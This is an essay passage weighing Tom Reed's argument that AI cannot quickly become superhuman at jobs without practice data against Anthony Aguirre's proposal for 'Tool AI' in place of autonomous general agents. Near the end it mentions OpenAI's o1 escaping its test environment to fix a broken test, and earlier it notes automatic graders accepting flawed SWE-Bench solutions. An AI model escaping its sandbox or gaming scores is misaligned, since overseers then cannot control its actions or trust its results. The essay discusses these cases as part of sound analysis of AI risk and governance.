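AI systems that automate AI research could, in theory, supply every missing skill, either by improving the general model or by building specialists. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this won't happen quickly for most jobs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The argument has four main steps:

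1. AI systems become good at what they can practise.
2. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record someone doing it successfully.
3. Learning more efficiently from data can't help if the relevant data don't exist.
4. A simulation can't fill the gap, because its designers don't know how real customers, voters or opponents will respond.

Programming is the main exception, because the written code is itself the work. By contrast, Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive records how companies win a second major round of investment. Learning such jobs from text would be like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models in the real economy before the models can become superhuman at most jobs.

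Automatic scores can mislead even in programming. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real programs. Suppose the graders accept 60% of a model's solutions, up from 40%, and maintainers would have accepted half of the original 40%. If maintainers would reject all the newly accepted solutions, the usable share is still 20%, but an AI researcher working only from the automatic score would see a large improvement.

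The medical comparisons support this concern, because changing the graders and questions reversed the ranking of OpenEvidence and the general models. AlphaEvolve's successes also fit Reed's argument, since they came where a program could measure them.

Results on unfamiliar games are evidence against a strict version of the first step. The general models that did well at ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers could learn a new task without a large archive of earlier attempts. Reed anticipates this objection and doubts that researchers could perfect such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Reed may be right about a perfect method, but a model with a good one could still learn many jobs soon after starting them.

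The argument is also little reason to worry less about skills with clear scores. A program can check whether an attack on a computer network succeeded, so automated research could make AI superhuman at hacking long before it could at diplomacy or surgery.

### Could society manage with tools alone?

Whether a general model and its tools count as one system or many affects whether a safety rule works. A planning model and a molecule-design model might each pass a test for dangerous chemistry, because the first can't design molecules and the second can't plan. Regulators who test them separately would miss what the two could do together, so they need to test a general model with the tools it will have.

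Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to prevent AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and superhumanly capable. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep The Future Human*, proposes "Tool AI" instead. This would include narrow superhuman systems such as AlphaGo and general systems that aren't superhuman. Engineers could also combine components into a highly capable whole, provided that people could monitor it and no component came close to a fully general agent.

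In Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Aguirre calls for people to make the important decisions and for firm limits on anything a system does by itself. He wants each limit to come with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical industries. For some properties, such as a working off switch, a mathematical proof might eventually provide that reason. He also calls for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

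In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre promises "almost" everything people want from AI, but concedes that cures for diseases would take longer. He accepts this delay because society can build more powerful systems later if someone finds a safe way, but can't undo a catastrophe.

A ban on general models would affect some fields more than others. Chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting would lose little, since specialised systems already lead there. Programming and mathematics would lose more, because their strongest systems are general models, which are increasingly autonomous. In medicine, a ban would not affect prediction tools, but it might slow work that requires ideas from several fields, as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture did in mathematics.

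One objection is that capable AI won't stay a tool. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be. Training for harder problems tends to make systems more persistent and agent-like, and companies encourage this because customers want it. The supplement mentions OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test.

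This is a serious problem for general models that learn to complete long tasks, but much less so for narrow tools. Years of improvement have made Stockfish better at chess without giving it any way to pursue goals outside the game. A world with only narrow tools therefore seems technically possible. Getting every company and government to accept it is harder because, as Gwern argued, a competitor can gain speed by removing people from decisions.

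Agents that build specialists add another difficulty. Without them, human engineers would have to develop each tool, and many small jobs might never get one. One compromise would be to confine a powerful general model to a secure laboratory and release only the specialists it builds, which follows Drexler's separation between developing a product and using it. Engineers could read and test a scheduling rule like AlphaEvolve's before using it, though a large neural network would be much harder to check. But someone would still have to build and control the general model, and if it were also autonomous and superhumanly capable, it would be what Aguirre wants to prevent.
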